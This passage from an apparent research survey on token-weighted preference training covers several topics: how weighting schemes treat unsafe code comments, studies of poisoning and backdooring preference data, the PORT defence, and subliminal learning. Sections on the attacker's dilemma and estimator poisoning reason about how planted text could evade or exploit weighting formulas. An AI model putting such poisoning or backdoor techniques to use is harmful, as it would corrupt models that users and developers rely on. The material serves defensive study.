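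*Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (Dong, 2025) replaced the oracle with a direct comparison between the model being trained and the reference model. The method, Selective-DPO, keeps 40% of tokens. In rejected responses, it gives priority to tokens that are more probable under the model being trained than under the reference model. On Arena-Hard, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.6% with DPO, 17.9% with Selective-DPO and a reference model of its own size, and 26.9% with Selective-DPO and a 33-billion-parameter reference model. Most of the gain evidently comes from the stronger reference model. Distillation, another way for the small model to learn from the large one, reached 24.7%.

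Selective-DPO can miss harmful advice that both models tend to give. If the large reference model also tends to recommend switching off certificate checking, the gap between the two models is small, and the mask leaves the advice out of training. A reference model that is less likely to give this advice reduces the problem, but a larger, more capable model isn't necessarily less likely to give it. Dong's tests cover difficult requests and multi-turn dialogue but not safety.

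### Weights from a judge's attention

Huang and colleagues' method, AttentionPO, avoids training a second model. It prompts the reference model with both answers to output a single token, "A" or "B", for the better one. A language model uses attention to draw information from earlier tokens, and attention gives each of those tokens a non-negative number. AttentionPO takes the numbers that link that output token to each token of the two answers in the model's last layer. It averages them over two rounds with the answers in opposite order, then scales them to average 1 within each answer.

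The weights are very uneven. In the training data for Llama 3 8B Instruct, the highest-weighted token in a rejected answer had on average about 10% of that answer's total weight, compared with about 0.3% for an equal share in an answer of average length. Some of the highest-weighted tokens were "Yes", "No", "False" and the beginnings of words such as "doesn't". These tokens can decide whether an answer is right, but unsafe advice doesn't have to contain any of them.

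On AlpacaEval, the same model scored 60.8% with AttentionPO and 49.0% with DPO. On Arena-Hard, it scored slightly lower with AttentionPO than with DPO. There was no safety benchmark. The judging prompt is about general quality, so the attention could well go to correctness and style even when the verdict should depend on whether a comment is safe.

A low attention weight is also hard to interpret. By the last layer, the internal state at each position contains information from the text before it. The verdict could therefore depend on an unsafe comment even if the attention falls mostly on the full stop after it, leaving the dangerous words with little weight. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the dispute over whether attention explains a model's output and don't assume that it does.

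They also tried asking the model to divide each answer into parts and rate the importance of each part from 1 to 5. This gave 58.0% on AlpacaEval and 61.4% on Arena-Hard, where AttentionPO scored well below that, at 52.1%. On this scale, the lowest weight is at least a fifth of the highest. But the model often failed to reproduce the answers accurately enough to match ratings to tokens, and only about a sixth of the training pairs were usable.

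### Weighting aimed at safety

Some methods use token weights specifically to make refusals more reliable. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, split safety training into two tasks. The model learns to imitate a refusal, including after the opening of a harmful answer, and a separate loss makes the complete harmful answer less probable. They call this DOOR. The weighted version, W-DOOR, gives each token of the refusal the weight

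$$w_t = \left(\frac{\pi^*_t}{\pi_{\text{ref},t}}\right)^{1/5}$$

where $\pi^*$ comes from a model that has already had safety training with DPO. The small exponent keeps the weights moderate. A refusal token that is ten times as probable under the safer model gets a weight of 1.58, and one that is a tenth as probable gets 0.63.

The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B (before the slash) and Gemma 2 2B (after it). The last row instead shows how often the models refused requests from a test of excessive caution. Lower is better in every row.

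| Test | DPO | DOOR | W-DOOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies a harmful opening | 21.0% / 6.0% | 5.5% / 0.9% | 3.4% / 0.5% |
| Attack spread over several turns | 52.1% / 44.6% | 48.9% / 52.5% | 44.7% / 34.7% |
| Optimized suffix (GCG) | 13.3% / 14.8% | 9.3% / 10.6% | 9.3% / 10.3% |
| Generated prompt (AutoDAN) | 13.8% / 4.8% | 9.5% / 1.5% | 8.8% / 2.0% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 45.6% / 43.8% | 40.7% / 40.7% | 44.0% / 44.0% |

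The separate losses account for most of the improvement over DPO when the attacker supplies a harmful opening. The weights add a smaller gain there and a larger one against attacks over several turns, but they also make the model refuse more harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the weights help because refusals and harmful answers share many unimportant words, so promoting those words in the refusal would counteract the penalty on the harmful answer.

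W-DOOR puts these weights only on the safe response, so a low weight can't reduce the penalty on harmful text in the other response. Errors in estimating the weights can still weaken the refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found noise in the weights. When they left out the training examples with harmful openings, most of the weight didn't fall on meaningful refusal words.

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, use weights on both responses, but only two per pair. They divide each response into its reasoning and its final answer, and another language model scores the harmfulness of each part. If $d_r$ and $d_a$ are the differences in harmfulness between the two responses for the reasoning and the answer, the weights are

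$$w_r = \frac{d_r}{d_r+d_a}, \qquad w_a = \frac{d_a}{d_r+d_a}$$

If the rejected reasoning is 4 points more harmful than the chosen reasoning, and the rejected answer is 1 point more harmful than the chosen answer, the reasoning gets a weight of 0.8 and the answer 0.2. The method targets responses in which safe reasoning leads to an unsafe answer, or unsafe reasoning to a safe one. These mismatches made up about 15% of the failures that Hu and colleagues found after an earlier stage of safety training. They report that the weighting makes models more robust to many kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around safety training) while preserving general usefulness.

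Weighting whole segments prevents a comment from having a lower weight than the code around it, but a mistake by the judging model then affects much more text. If the model rates the final answers as equally harmful, $d_a$ is zero and the whole final answer gets no training signal. Hu and colleagues also keep only pairs with a large enough difference in overall harm, so if an unsafe comment is the only harmful difference between two responses and the model misses it, the pair never enters training.

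*Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) presents a more recent method of this kind, which sets separate safety targets for the reasoning and the answer. Of the methods compared, it had the lowest average rates of unsafe content in both parts.

These results and those of TIS-DPO are good evidence that unequal weights don't make a model unsafe in general. But as in the AAO tests, most of the requests were openly harmful, which gives an estimator many more chances to detect the harm than a single bad comment in a helpful script would.

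### Harm that the estimator has not learned

The quality of an estimator is limited by the labels it learns from. Yang and colleagues trained the SePO oracle on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 graded answers on instruction-following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Harmfulness wasn't a separate criterion. An answer with a dangerous security tip might get a low grade, but it could also get a high one for being thorough. The oracle would then learn that such tips are good, or learn nothing consistent about them.

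Rare harms are a problem even with careful labels. If an unsafe comment appears in 30 of 60,000 pairs, an oracle trained on half the data has about 15 examples to learn from. That may be enough to lower the comment's probability slightly, but SePO trains on the comment's tokens only if their scores rank low within the answer. TIS-DPO would treat the same comment roughly as plain DPO does.

Wrong labels can also cause errors in an estimator, though TIS-DPO is surprisingly robust to random ones. When Liu and colleagues swapped the responses in 20% of the pairs, its share of safe responses fell from 96.7% to 93.2%, while DPO's fell from 74.4% to 65.2%. Random swaps leave most examples of any given harm correctly labelled, but a consistent error, such as annotators always rewarding extra tips, leaves the estimator no correct examples to learn from. Deliberately poisoned data could have the same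 effect.

An estimator may also learn to treat a type of text as a mark of quality regardless of its content. Headings, friendly introductions and code comments are plausible cases. If commented code tends to win comparisons, the positive model in TIS-DPO will assign higher probability to the symbol that starts a comment and the usual phrases that follow it, which lowers their weights in a rejected answer.

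### The unsafe comment with invented weights

Suppose the comment in the rejected Python script is "# If the upload fails, set verify=False to skip the check." The probability ratios below are invented to show how the formula works. One estimator was trained on enough security-related pairs to detect the bad advice, while the other has learned only to associate comments with good code.

| Part of the comment | Tokens | Ratio, informed estimator | Weight | Ratio, uninformed estimator | Weight |
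|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "#" | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.33 |
| "If the upload fails, set" | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 |
| "verify=False" | 3 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 1 | 1.00 |
| "to skip the check." | 5 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 | 0.50 |

The informed estimator gives the 15 tokens an average weight of 1.10, so the comment as a whole gets slightly more correction than under plain DPO. The correction is also in the right place, so the model can keep the harmless beginning and learn to finish the comment differently, perhaps by recommending a longer timeout.

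The uninformed estimator gives an average weight of 0.59. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model halves the probability of every token in the comment, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.43, compared with 0.30 under plain DPO and 0.28 with the informed estimator. The comment still gets more than half of its usual correction. Even if every token had the minimum weight of 0.22, the loss would fall to 0.58.

A mask like SePO's makes the difference much larger. Suppose the oracle ranks the tokens in the same order, and at least 60 other tokens in the 200-token script have ratios below 1. The uninformed oracle then selects no part of the comment, so halving the comment's probability leaves the loss at 0.69. The informed oracle could select the last eight tokens, unless worse code took their places.

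So the accidental case is possible under both methods, but under TIS-DPO it takes a more specific error and does less damage. How often it happens in practice is unknown. Liu and colleagues publish example weights only for openly harmful requests, such as how to get into a neighbour's bank account, and not for comments in ordinary code.

### How comments sway models that judge code

Research on models that review code gives some indirect evidence about whether they treat comments as irrelevant. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected a correct and an incorrect solution to each of 200 programming problems in each of five languages. They removed the existing comments, inserted short new ones that left the code's behaviour unchanged, and asked models whether each solution was correct. The table shows the accuracy of two models on Python.

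| Inserted comment | GPT-4o, correct code | GPT-4o, incorrect code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, incorrect code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | 64.2% | 80.7% |
| Claims that the code is correct | 92.2% | 51.0% | 82.8% | 65.3% |
| Implies an expert author | 84.6% | 60.8% | 63.2% | 81.3% |
| Describes the wrong task | 60.5% | 82.5% | 48.7% | 85.5% |

The words "correct code" in a comment made both models accept more incorrect programs. Comments that described the wrong task made them reject many correct ones, with a drop of 26.7 points for GPT-4o on Java. Asking the models to write test cases before judging didn't remove the problem.

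A comment with this much influence on the verdict could get a high weight in a method like AttentionPO, which would increase the penalty on an unsafe comment in a rejected response. But if a model also picks the preferred response, a confident comment may lead it to choose the unsafe script, and the high weight would then teach the model being trained to repeat the advice. Moon and colleagues measured verdicts, not token weights, so their results don't show which effect would be larger.

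Newer models are probably harder to mislead. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) notes that models that reason before answering judge code better than those that don't. In a test it describes, all but one of twelve current models missed at most 3.5% of faulty hardware designs, although some rejected more than half of the correct ones. But token-weighting experiments have often used small or older models as estimators, including Llama 2 7B in TIS-DPO and a 1.1-billion-parameter oracle in SePO.

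These studies evaluate code by whether it works, so a good judge should ignore persuasive comments. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tests for the same weakness by adding a long self-justifying note to one of two identical programs. In the unsafe Python example, the code works and the comment is the only thing wrong with the answer, so the judge should pay attention to the comment. Training a model to discount comments when it judges code could make it a more accurate reviewer but also make it more likely to miss the harmful advice when it estimates token weights.

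## Poisoned preference data under token weighting

In the examples so far, the unsafe comment entered the training data by accident. But preference data often comes from crowdworkers, public datasets or user feedback, so an attacker may be able to contribute pairs. The attacker can then choose what the answers contain and which one is labeled better. Researchers have studied such attacks for several years, almost always with equal weights on all tokens. Their experiments show what poisoned pairs can do to a model, and the weight formulas suggest how token weighting would change those effects.

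### Attacks on training with equal weights

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a malicious annotator who adds a secret trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the poison could reach the language model only through a reward model. Poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs was enough to lower the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73.3% to 42.5%, without lowering its accuracy on ordinary prompts. But the language model became harmful only when the attacker controlled about 5% of the pairs, or 3% when all the poison concerned a single topic.

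An attack can work without a trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added pairs whose chosen answers praised or criticized a particular company or group. The added pairs made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of another. A reward model then scored the language model's answers, and the language model trained on the highest-scoring ones. After three rounds, 18 of 24 attacks had succeeded. In the most extreme cases, the model mentioned the target in at least 95% of its top-ranked answers, even when the prompt was unrelated to the target.

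Models trained with DPO vary widely in how susceptible they are to poisoned data. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 models on data in which 3% of the pairs had a trigger in the prompt and a chosen answer rewritten to mention a target name. Averaged over four names, the trigger raised the frequency of the name by 0.7 to 81.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant.

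Choosing which pairs to poison makes an attack more efficient. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on clean pairs, then poisoned the pairs that this model separated by the widest margin. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, Llama 2 7B scored 3.42 with 0.5% of selected poison, compared with 3.43 for 4% of randomly chosen poison and 2.93 for 5%. After two passes, however, 0.5% of selected poison produced a score of 2.09, hardly higher than the same amount of random poison did. The attacker also needs a close copy of the target model, because the most effective pairs for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for the two other models in the study.

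### The attacker's dilemma

When harmful text has a low token weight, training barely penalises it in a rejected answer but also barely reinforces it in a chosen one. An attacker who wants to teach a model a new behaviour therefore needs the tokens that teach it to carry enough weight.

Suppose an attacker wants a model to recommend switching off certificate checking, and plants the unsafe Python comment in chosen answers. If 1% of the pairs would be enough at full weight, the attacker would need about 4.5% at a weight of 0.22, assuming the pairs' effects add up. With D2PO's exponential decay, a comment at token 200 would have to appear in 57% of the pairs. If the comment were masked, no number of pairs would teach it directly.

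But planted text often gets a high weight, because many schemes favour text that stands out. An unexpected company name has a low probability, so ConfPO trains on it. AAO gives full weight or more to a word that resembles nothing in the other answer, and GAW-PO gives every chosen token a weight of 1. Under D2PO, an attacker can get a high weight by mentioning the name in the first sentence. These schemes might block a badly placed attack, but an attacker who knows the formula could easily adapt.

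Token weighting protects a model only if planted text gets less weight than clean text. Lowering all the weights together wouldn't help. That has the same effect as a smaller $\beta$, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found that DPO becomes easier to poison as $\beta$ falls, because the model can move further from the reference model.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses an attacker with less control, who can flip labels in a fixed dataset but can't write new pairs. This attacker can't reword harmful text or move it to a better position, but still has some control over the weights by choosing which labels to flip.

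High token weights don't guarantee that poisoning succeeds. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, models trained with plain DPO learned to rank the planted answers above the alternatives, but they wrote such answers much less often when given new prompts.

An attacker might also want to preserve a harmful behavior that the model already has. Adding new rejected answers with the harm in masked text would not help, since leaving the harm out would have the same effect. The attacker would have to reduce the penalty in pairs that honest annotators supply. Flipping the labels on those pairs would reward the behavior instead of penalizing it, but a reviewer who checks labels could notice the change.

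### Planting the behaviour before preference training

The dilemma disappears if the model learns the harmful behaviour at an earlier stage, where every token has full weight. Preference training then only has to leave the behaviour unchanged, and low weights make that more likely.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on two stages of training. In the supervised fine-tuning data, they replaced 0.5% of the 4,500 refusals (about 22 examples) with harmful answers to prompts containing a trigger. DPO on clean data then reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. But when they also poisoned up to 1% of the preference pairs, the success rate rose to nearly 100%. When they poisoned only the preference pairs, they had to poison 2% of them to reach 100% on the smallest model. They conclude that alignment training had deactivated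 the backdoor without removing it.

Clean preference training doesn't always have this effect. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a planted behaviour in a 3-billion-parameter model still succeeded more than 50% of the time after DPO on 10,000 pairs of mathematical solutions. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), one attack's success rate was 22.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 24.2% after DPO.

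The difference probably comes from the content of the preference data. Sanderson and colleagues used pairs in which annotators had compared answers for harmlessness, so the rejected answers often contained the kind of harm that the backdoor produced. The mathematics pairs in *Thought-Transfer* were not directly related to the planted behaviour. If clean DPO works by penalizing related harm, a mask that excludes the harmful tokens could make harmlessness data behave more like mathematics data. None of these experiments used token weights, so this remains a conjecture.

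Developers may even use a single dataset for both stages. Baumgärtner and colleagues describe a common practice in which developers first fine-tune the model on the chosen answers, then train the reward model on the complete pairs. If a developer fine-tuned on the chosen answers before token-weighted DPO, a harmful comment in one of them would get full weight during fine-tuning. Masking comments during DPO would be too late to keep the model from learning it. If the mask also covered comments in rejected answers, it would prevent those answers from correcting what the model had learned.

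### A lesson in one harmless word

A model can learn to be harmful from words that aren't harmful themselves. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) took harmful requests that a model had refused, added a trigger to each, and paired each with a single word of agreement. They mixed these examples with harmless instructions and with ordinary refusals of other harmful requests, so the training data contained no harmful answers.

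About 50 such examples were enough, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 or 10,000. With the trigger, Llama 3.2 1B gave harmful answers to about 80% of new requests that it had previously refused, compared with less than 15% without it. The fine-tuned model nearly always began with the word of agreement and then usually continued with the harmful content on its own. GPT-3.5 also learned to agree, but it stopped after that word and produced almost nothing harmful.

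Removing the harmful requests from the training data weakened the attack but did not eliminate it. Llama 3.2 1B then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time with the trigger and 5% without it, and it needed about 150 examples to learn to agree reliably.

Tan and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't directly show what preference training would do. But one can imagine a preference pair with the word of agreement as the chosen answer and a refusal as the rejected one. Leaving aside the marker that ends an answer, the formulas give the chosen word plenty of weight:

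| Scheme | Weight of a one-word chosen answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| D2PO | The highest in the answer | It comes first |
| ConfPO | 1 | Its probability equals the average for the answer |
| AttentionPO | 1 | Weights average 1 within each answer |
| OTPO | 1 | The weights of each answer add up to the shorter answer's length |

OTPO would also weaken the tokens that oppose the attack. If the refusal has 20 tokens, their weights must add up to 1 as well, so their average weight is 0.05. Training would promote the agreement at full strength but hardly penalize any individual token of the refusal.

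A short answer avoids the dilemma in all four schemes. Weights on harmful text can't help, because the training data contains none. Whether the attack does damage depends on what the model does after it agrees, and shallow alignment leaves models prone to comply at that point. Models that can still refuse after an opening word of agreement would be much harder to attack this way.

### Triggers in the prompt

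In most backdoor experiments, the trigger is in the prompt. Preference training computes a loss only on the answers, so the trigger has no token weight under any scheme, including plain DPO. The model can still learn to respond to the trigger because, like masked text in an answer, it serves as context for later tokens.

Recent triggers are also harder to recognize. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced fixed phrases with many natural remarks that share an emotional tone, and added them to violent requests. It used the poisoned pairs for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With 1% poisoning, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 71.7% of violent requests that came with remarks it hadn't seen in training, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with one fixed trigger. With 10% poisoning, the figures were 85.6% and 51.2%. The models weren't very safe to begin with, as they also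 gave harmful answers to about a quarter of prompts that weren't the target of the attack.

Dutta and colleagues tested six existing defences on a smaller model that gave harmful answers to 75.8% of requests with unseen triggers. The best defence lowered this to 53.2%, while the worst left it almost unchanged at 75.2%.

Token weighting can affect such an attack only through the answers. The chosen answer complies with the request and the rejected one refuses, so the difference usually appears in the first few words. Because D2PO gives these words the highest weights, its decay would do little to stop the backdoor. To stop it, a scheme would need to detect that compliance is wrong for this request and lower the weight of the compliant answer.

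Masked text inside an answer can act as a trigger, just as text in the prompt can. Suppose an attacker supplies a chosen Python script that contains a harmless but unusual comment, followed by a line that switches off certificate checking. Training can teach the model to write the unsafe line after that comment even if the comment is masked, but only if the line itself has weight. A user whose existing code contains a similar comment might then receive the unsafe line.

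### Comments, docstrings and selective review

Attacks on code models have already used text that reviewers tend to ignore. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) poisoned the training data of models that suggest code. They put insecure code in comments and docstrings (descriptions written inside functions), where security tools that analyse executable code can overlook it. The models later suggested the insecure code as part of working programs. In a more covert version, the researchers left the most suspicious part of the code out of the planted text, and models could still suggest the complete insecure code.

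These models learned by imitation, with a loss on comments as well as code. Masking the comments would have removed the direct training signal from them, so in this case token weighting would work against the attacker.

The same assumption can also mislead reviewers. A developer can't read hundreds of thousands of pairs, so reviewers may use token weights to choose which passages to check. In the Python example, they would read the highlighted code and skip the comment. If the developer later trains another model on the same answers with equal weights, the comment will count in full, even though the dataset seemed to have passed review.

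High-weight text can also look harmless when it isn't. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, a reviewer would see only a word of agreement. Tan and colleagues suggest looking for patterns across examples, such as the same one-word answer to many unrelated prompts, or the same addition at the end of many prompts. A list of the most important tokens in each answer would not show the repeated addition, because prompts have no token weights.

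Reading every example isn't enough to detect poisoning either. Rando and Tramèr point out that safety datasets are supposed to contain harmful prompts and answers, so finding harmful text doesn't reveal an attack. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a language model write their planted answers to closely resemble the originals. When Dutta and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to find their poisoned examples, it did better the more they told it about the attack, but a real developer wouldn't know those details in advance.

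### When the estimator learns from poisoned pairs

The data used to train the weight estimator could matter more than the weight formula. TIS-DPO usually estimates weights by comparing two models trained on the preference pairs, so poisoned pairs affect the estimator as well as the final model. SePO's oracle has the same problem if it is trained on poisoned pairs. Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning only 0.5% of the data can make a reward model wrong more often than right on prompts with a trigger. They measured judgements of complete answers, but an estimator that scores tokens could plausibly learn the same reversal.

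The formulas show how much this could matter. Take a poisoned pair with a trigger in the prompt, a harmful chosen answer and a refusal as the rejected answer. An independent estimator, trained on clean data, should recognize the harmful text as bad and the refusal as good. A poisoned estimator that has fully learned the backdoor would judge them the other way round. If every token reaches one of the limits that Liu and colleagues set for TIS-DPO, the weights are as follows:

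| Part of the poisoned pair | Independent estimator | Poisoned estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chosen answer | 0.61 | 4.48 |
| Refusal as rejected answer | 0.22 | 1.65 |
| Average, for answers of equal length | 0.41 | 3.07 |

An honest pair would have an average weight of 3.07 with either estimator, so the independent estimator reduces the poison's influence relative to honest pairs by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. If 5% of the pairs were poisoned, they would account for 0.7% of the total influence on the model at the start of training, compared with the full 5% under the poisoned estimator. Real weights would rarely all reach the limits, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

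An independent estimator doesn't necessarily disapprove of planted text. Baumgärtner and colleagues tested how often reward models preferred a planted answer to the originally preferred one:

| Dataset | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 22.2% | 87.8% |
| SHP | 64.7% | 89.8% |

SHP consists of answers from Reddit, while the planted answers were written by a language model. The planted answers' better style may explain why even the clean reward model usually preferred them. An estimator trained on clean Reddit data could also give planted text a high weight because it is well written.

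Baumgärtner and colleagues also used clean reward models to choose among answers from the poisoned language models. The clean reward models picked few answers with the planted content until most of the available answers contained it. They therefore suggest getting the data for the reward model and the language model from different sources. The same separation makes sense for token weights, although they didn't test retraining the language model on the clean reward models' choices.

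If an independent estimator scores the planted text as neutral, the attack works about as well under TIS-DPO as under plain DPO, while SePO would probably mask the text. But a poisoned SePO oracle would probably select the planted words and strengthen the attack.

An attacker could also use poisoned pairs to make the estimator give low weights to harmful tokens in honest data. This would be the most direct way for poisoned data to help harm escape correction through its token weight. Suppose the poisoned pairs contain only harmless comments but consistently reward answers with more of them. The estimator might then treat comments as a mark of quality and give a low weight to an unsafe comment in an answer that an honest annotator rejected. Under TIS-DPO, the weight could fall from 1.65 to 0.22, which would remove 87% of the penalty even though every honest label is correct. Apparently nobody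 has tested this kind of attack, and it would have to outweigh honest pairs that teach the estimator about unsafe comments.

### PORT as a defence against wrong labels

Token weighting can also reduce the influence of bad data. Zhu and colleagues designed PORT, published in November 2026, for datasets with many wrong labels. At each position, PORT compares the chosen answer's token with the rejected answer's token. It ranks the probabilities that the model gives these tokens among those of all tokens in the current training batch, with ranks running from 0 to 1. If $F_t^+$ and $F_t^-$ are the ranks of the chosen and rejected tokens, both tokens get the weight

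$$w_t = \gamma\exp\left(-\rho\,(F_t^- - F_t^+)\right)$$

A rejected token that is much more probable than its chosen counterpart may mean that someone has swapped the labels, so PORT lowers the weight at that position. The experiments use $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.3$, which keep the weights between 1.11 and 2.02, so no token comes close to being masked. If the model already writes an unsafe comment confidently, the comment's weight in a rejected answer will tend to be low, but never less than 74% of the weight at a position with equal ranks.

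Zhu and colleagues trained on harmlessness data with randomly flipped labels and then gave each model the same 100 safety prompts. The table shows the share of answers that a classifier judged safe:

| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Best of the other methods | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 54% | 56% |
| 30% | 42% | 53% | 55% |
| 40% | 38% | 48% | 53% |

PORT's lead over plain DPO is large and grows with the share of wrong labels. Its lead over the best alternative is only two to five answers out of 100, too few to be sure the difference is real. Safe answers also weren't necessarily useful. In the published example, the model responds to a request for help with a murder by chatting about its family and weekend plans.

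It is also unclear how much of PORT's robustness comes from the differences between token weights. PORT raises the average weight to about 1.5, which has the same effect as raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.15. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a larger $\beta$ makes DPO harder to poison, so the higher average may explain some of the robustness. When Zhu and colleagues tuned the settings on separate data, changing $\gamma$ affected the results more than changing $\rho$, which controls the differences between tokens. They did not report a test with random weights or with $\rho$ at zero.

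The ranks are also a rough indicator of bad data. In PORT's theory, the weight should depend on how likely a label is to be wrong and how strongly the token affects the gradient. The difference in ranks correlated at 0.45 with the estimate of this quantity, so it explains about a fifth of the variation. Comparing tokens by position makes little sense once two answers diverge, since the tenth word of one may have nothing to do with the tenth word of the other.

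Random flips are an easier test than a deliberate attack because honest pairs on the same kinds of prompt contradict them. When flips always come with a trigger, the model can learn a consistent rule that few honest examples contradict. *TPO*, which weights whole pairs rather than tokens, was also tested on flips chosen by their margin, but PORT's experiments include neither chosen flips nor triggers.

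At the start of training, PORT would probably give some protection against a backdoor. A model that normally refuses harmful requests assigns the refusal a higher probability than the harmful answer, so a flipped pair gets low weights. Even in the extreme case, the flipped pair's weights would be 55% of those in an honest pair, and an attacker could compensate with 1.8 times as many poisoned pairs.

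This protection would also weaken as training continues, because PORT recalculates the ranks with the current model. Once the model starts to learn the backdoor, the trigger makes the harmful answer more probable, and the weights of the poisoned pairs rise. The method may also start helping too late. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis of random flips, lowering the weights of suspicious pairs early in training removes more useful signal than noise. The method should help only after the model has learned to separate most of the clean pairs, and by then the model may have learned the backdoor too.

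## Hidden signals in text that looks unimportant

A careful reader could have seen the planted text in most of these attacks, whether it was a company name, a word of agreement or a line of insecure code. But training data can also change a model's behaviour when no single token is visibly connected to the change. Token weighting depends on deciding which tokens matter. If a token's apparent meaning is a poor guide to its effect on the model, weighting may remove or strengthen effects that nobody noticed.

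### A preference learned from numbers

The best-known example is subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced in 2025. They gave one model, the teacher, a standing instruction such as "You love cats" and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and separators. A second model, the student, then learned to imitate the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than before this training.

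Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Qwen2.5 7B, using 10,000 lists per dataset. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, it did so in up to 50.4%. At the same setting, the figure fell to 12.9% when they tested the model without the standard system prompt used in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on, so they called it fragile.

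*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, found the effect with add-ons of every size and with full training, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. Full training needed up to a million lists. The reply also tested DPO, with the teacher's list as the chosen response and an ordinary model's list as the rejected one. About 26,000 pairs had almost no effect, but about 250,000 passed on the preference at every size.

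Subliminal learning is also imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that in 75.3% of 900 evaluations, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own. This makes it an unreliable way to plant a chosen trait, but it is still a problem for a developer who doesn't want any hidden change.

The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same base model. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarize a theorem that Cloud and colleagues proved for this case. One small enough step of gradient descent on any teacher output moves the student towards the teacher in parameter space, whatever the text is about. The theorem does not give the size of that movement. Egan and colleagues also produced the effect with seven new kinds of task.

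Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a more concrete explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal state in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector, and the student learns a similar vector by imitating the teacher's numbers. Part of the vector's effect on the numbers is specific to one model, which would explain why a different model learns little from the numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* does report transfer between different models through open-ended text, but notes that this isn't strictly subliminal because the text keeps faint associations with its subject.

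### The few tokens that carry a trait

Researchers have tested how masking some tokens affects subliminal learning, though only in imitation training. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) builds on a finding by Schrodi and colleagues. When teachers with different traits always choose their most probable token, they write nearly identical lists. The few tokens where they differ are called divergence tokens, and masking them largely suppresses subliminal learning.

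Weckbecker and colleagues compared this method with gradient-based scores that estimate how much each token contributes to the trait. For a dog-loving teacher, training on the 10% of tokens with the highest scores had the same effect as training on all of them. Those tokens included only a fifth of the divergence tokens, so a mask that misses even a minority of divergence tokens may leave much of the effect. For an elephant-loving teacher, the scores separated influential tokens from the rest less clearly.

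Masking 90% of the text can therefore leave a hidden effect intact, while masking a different 10% can remove most of it. Estimates of token quality offer no obvious way to distinguish these cases, since one three-digit number looks as unimportant as another. Finding divergence tokens requires comparison teachers with other traits, and the gradient scores require examples of the behaviour in question. ConfPO might well keep the divergence tokens, though nobody seems to have tested this. It trains on the less predictable tokens, and different teachers are more likely to disagree where several numbers are plausible.

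### Hidden effects of ordinary preference pairs

In preference training, a trait can pass from a judge to a student model through the labels alone. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a neutral student wrote five number lists for each prompt. The judge was a copy of the same model, instructed to love a particular animal. The chosen response was the list that gained the most probability from this instruction, and the rejected response was the one that gained the least. The student wrote all the text, so the judge contributed only its choices. DPO on these pairs shifted the student's preference towards the judge's animal, and DPO with swapped labels shifted it away. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas, and in some cases a second round of writing and judging strengthened it.

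Number lists are an artificial case, but ordinary preference data can have the same kind of effect. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, describe a way to choose pairs for a hidden purpose, called logit-linear selection. Let $b_t$ be the amount by which an instruction, such as one to answer in Spanish, raises the log-probability that a scoring model gives to token $t$. The score of a pair is then

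$$\Delta = \sum_t b_t^+ - \sum_t b_t^-$$

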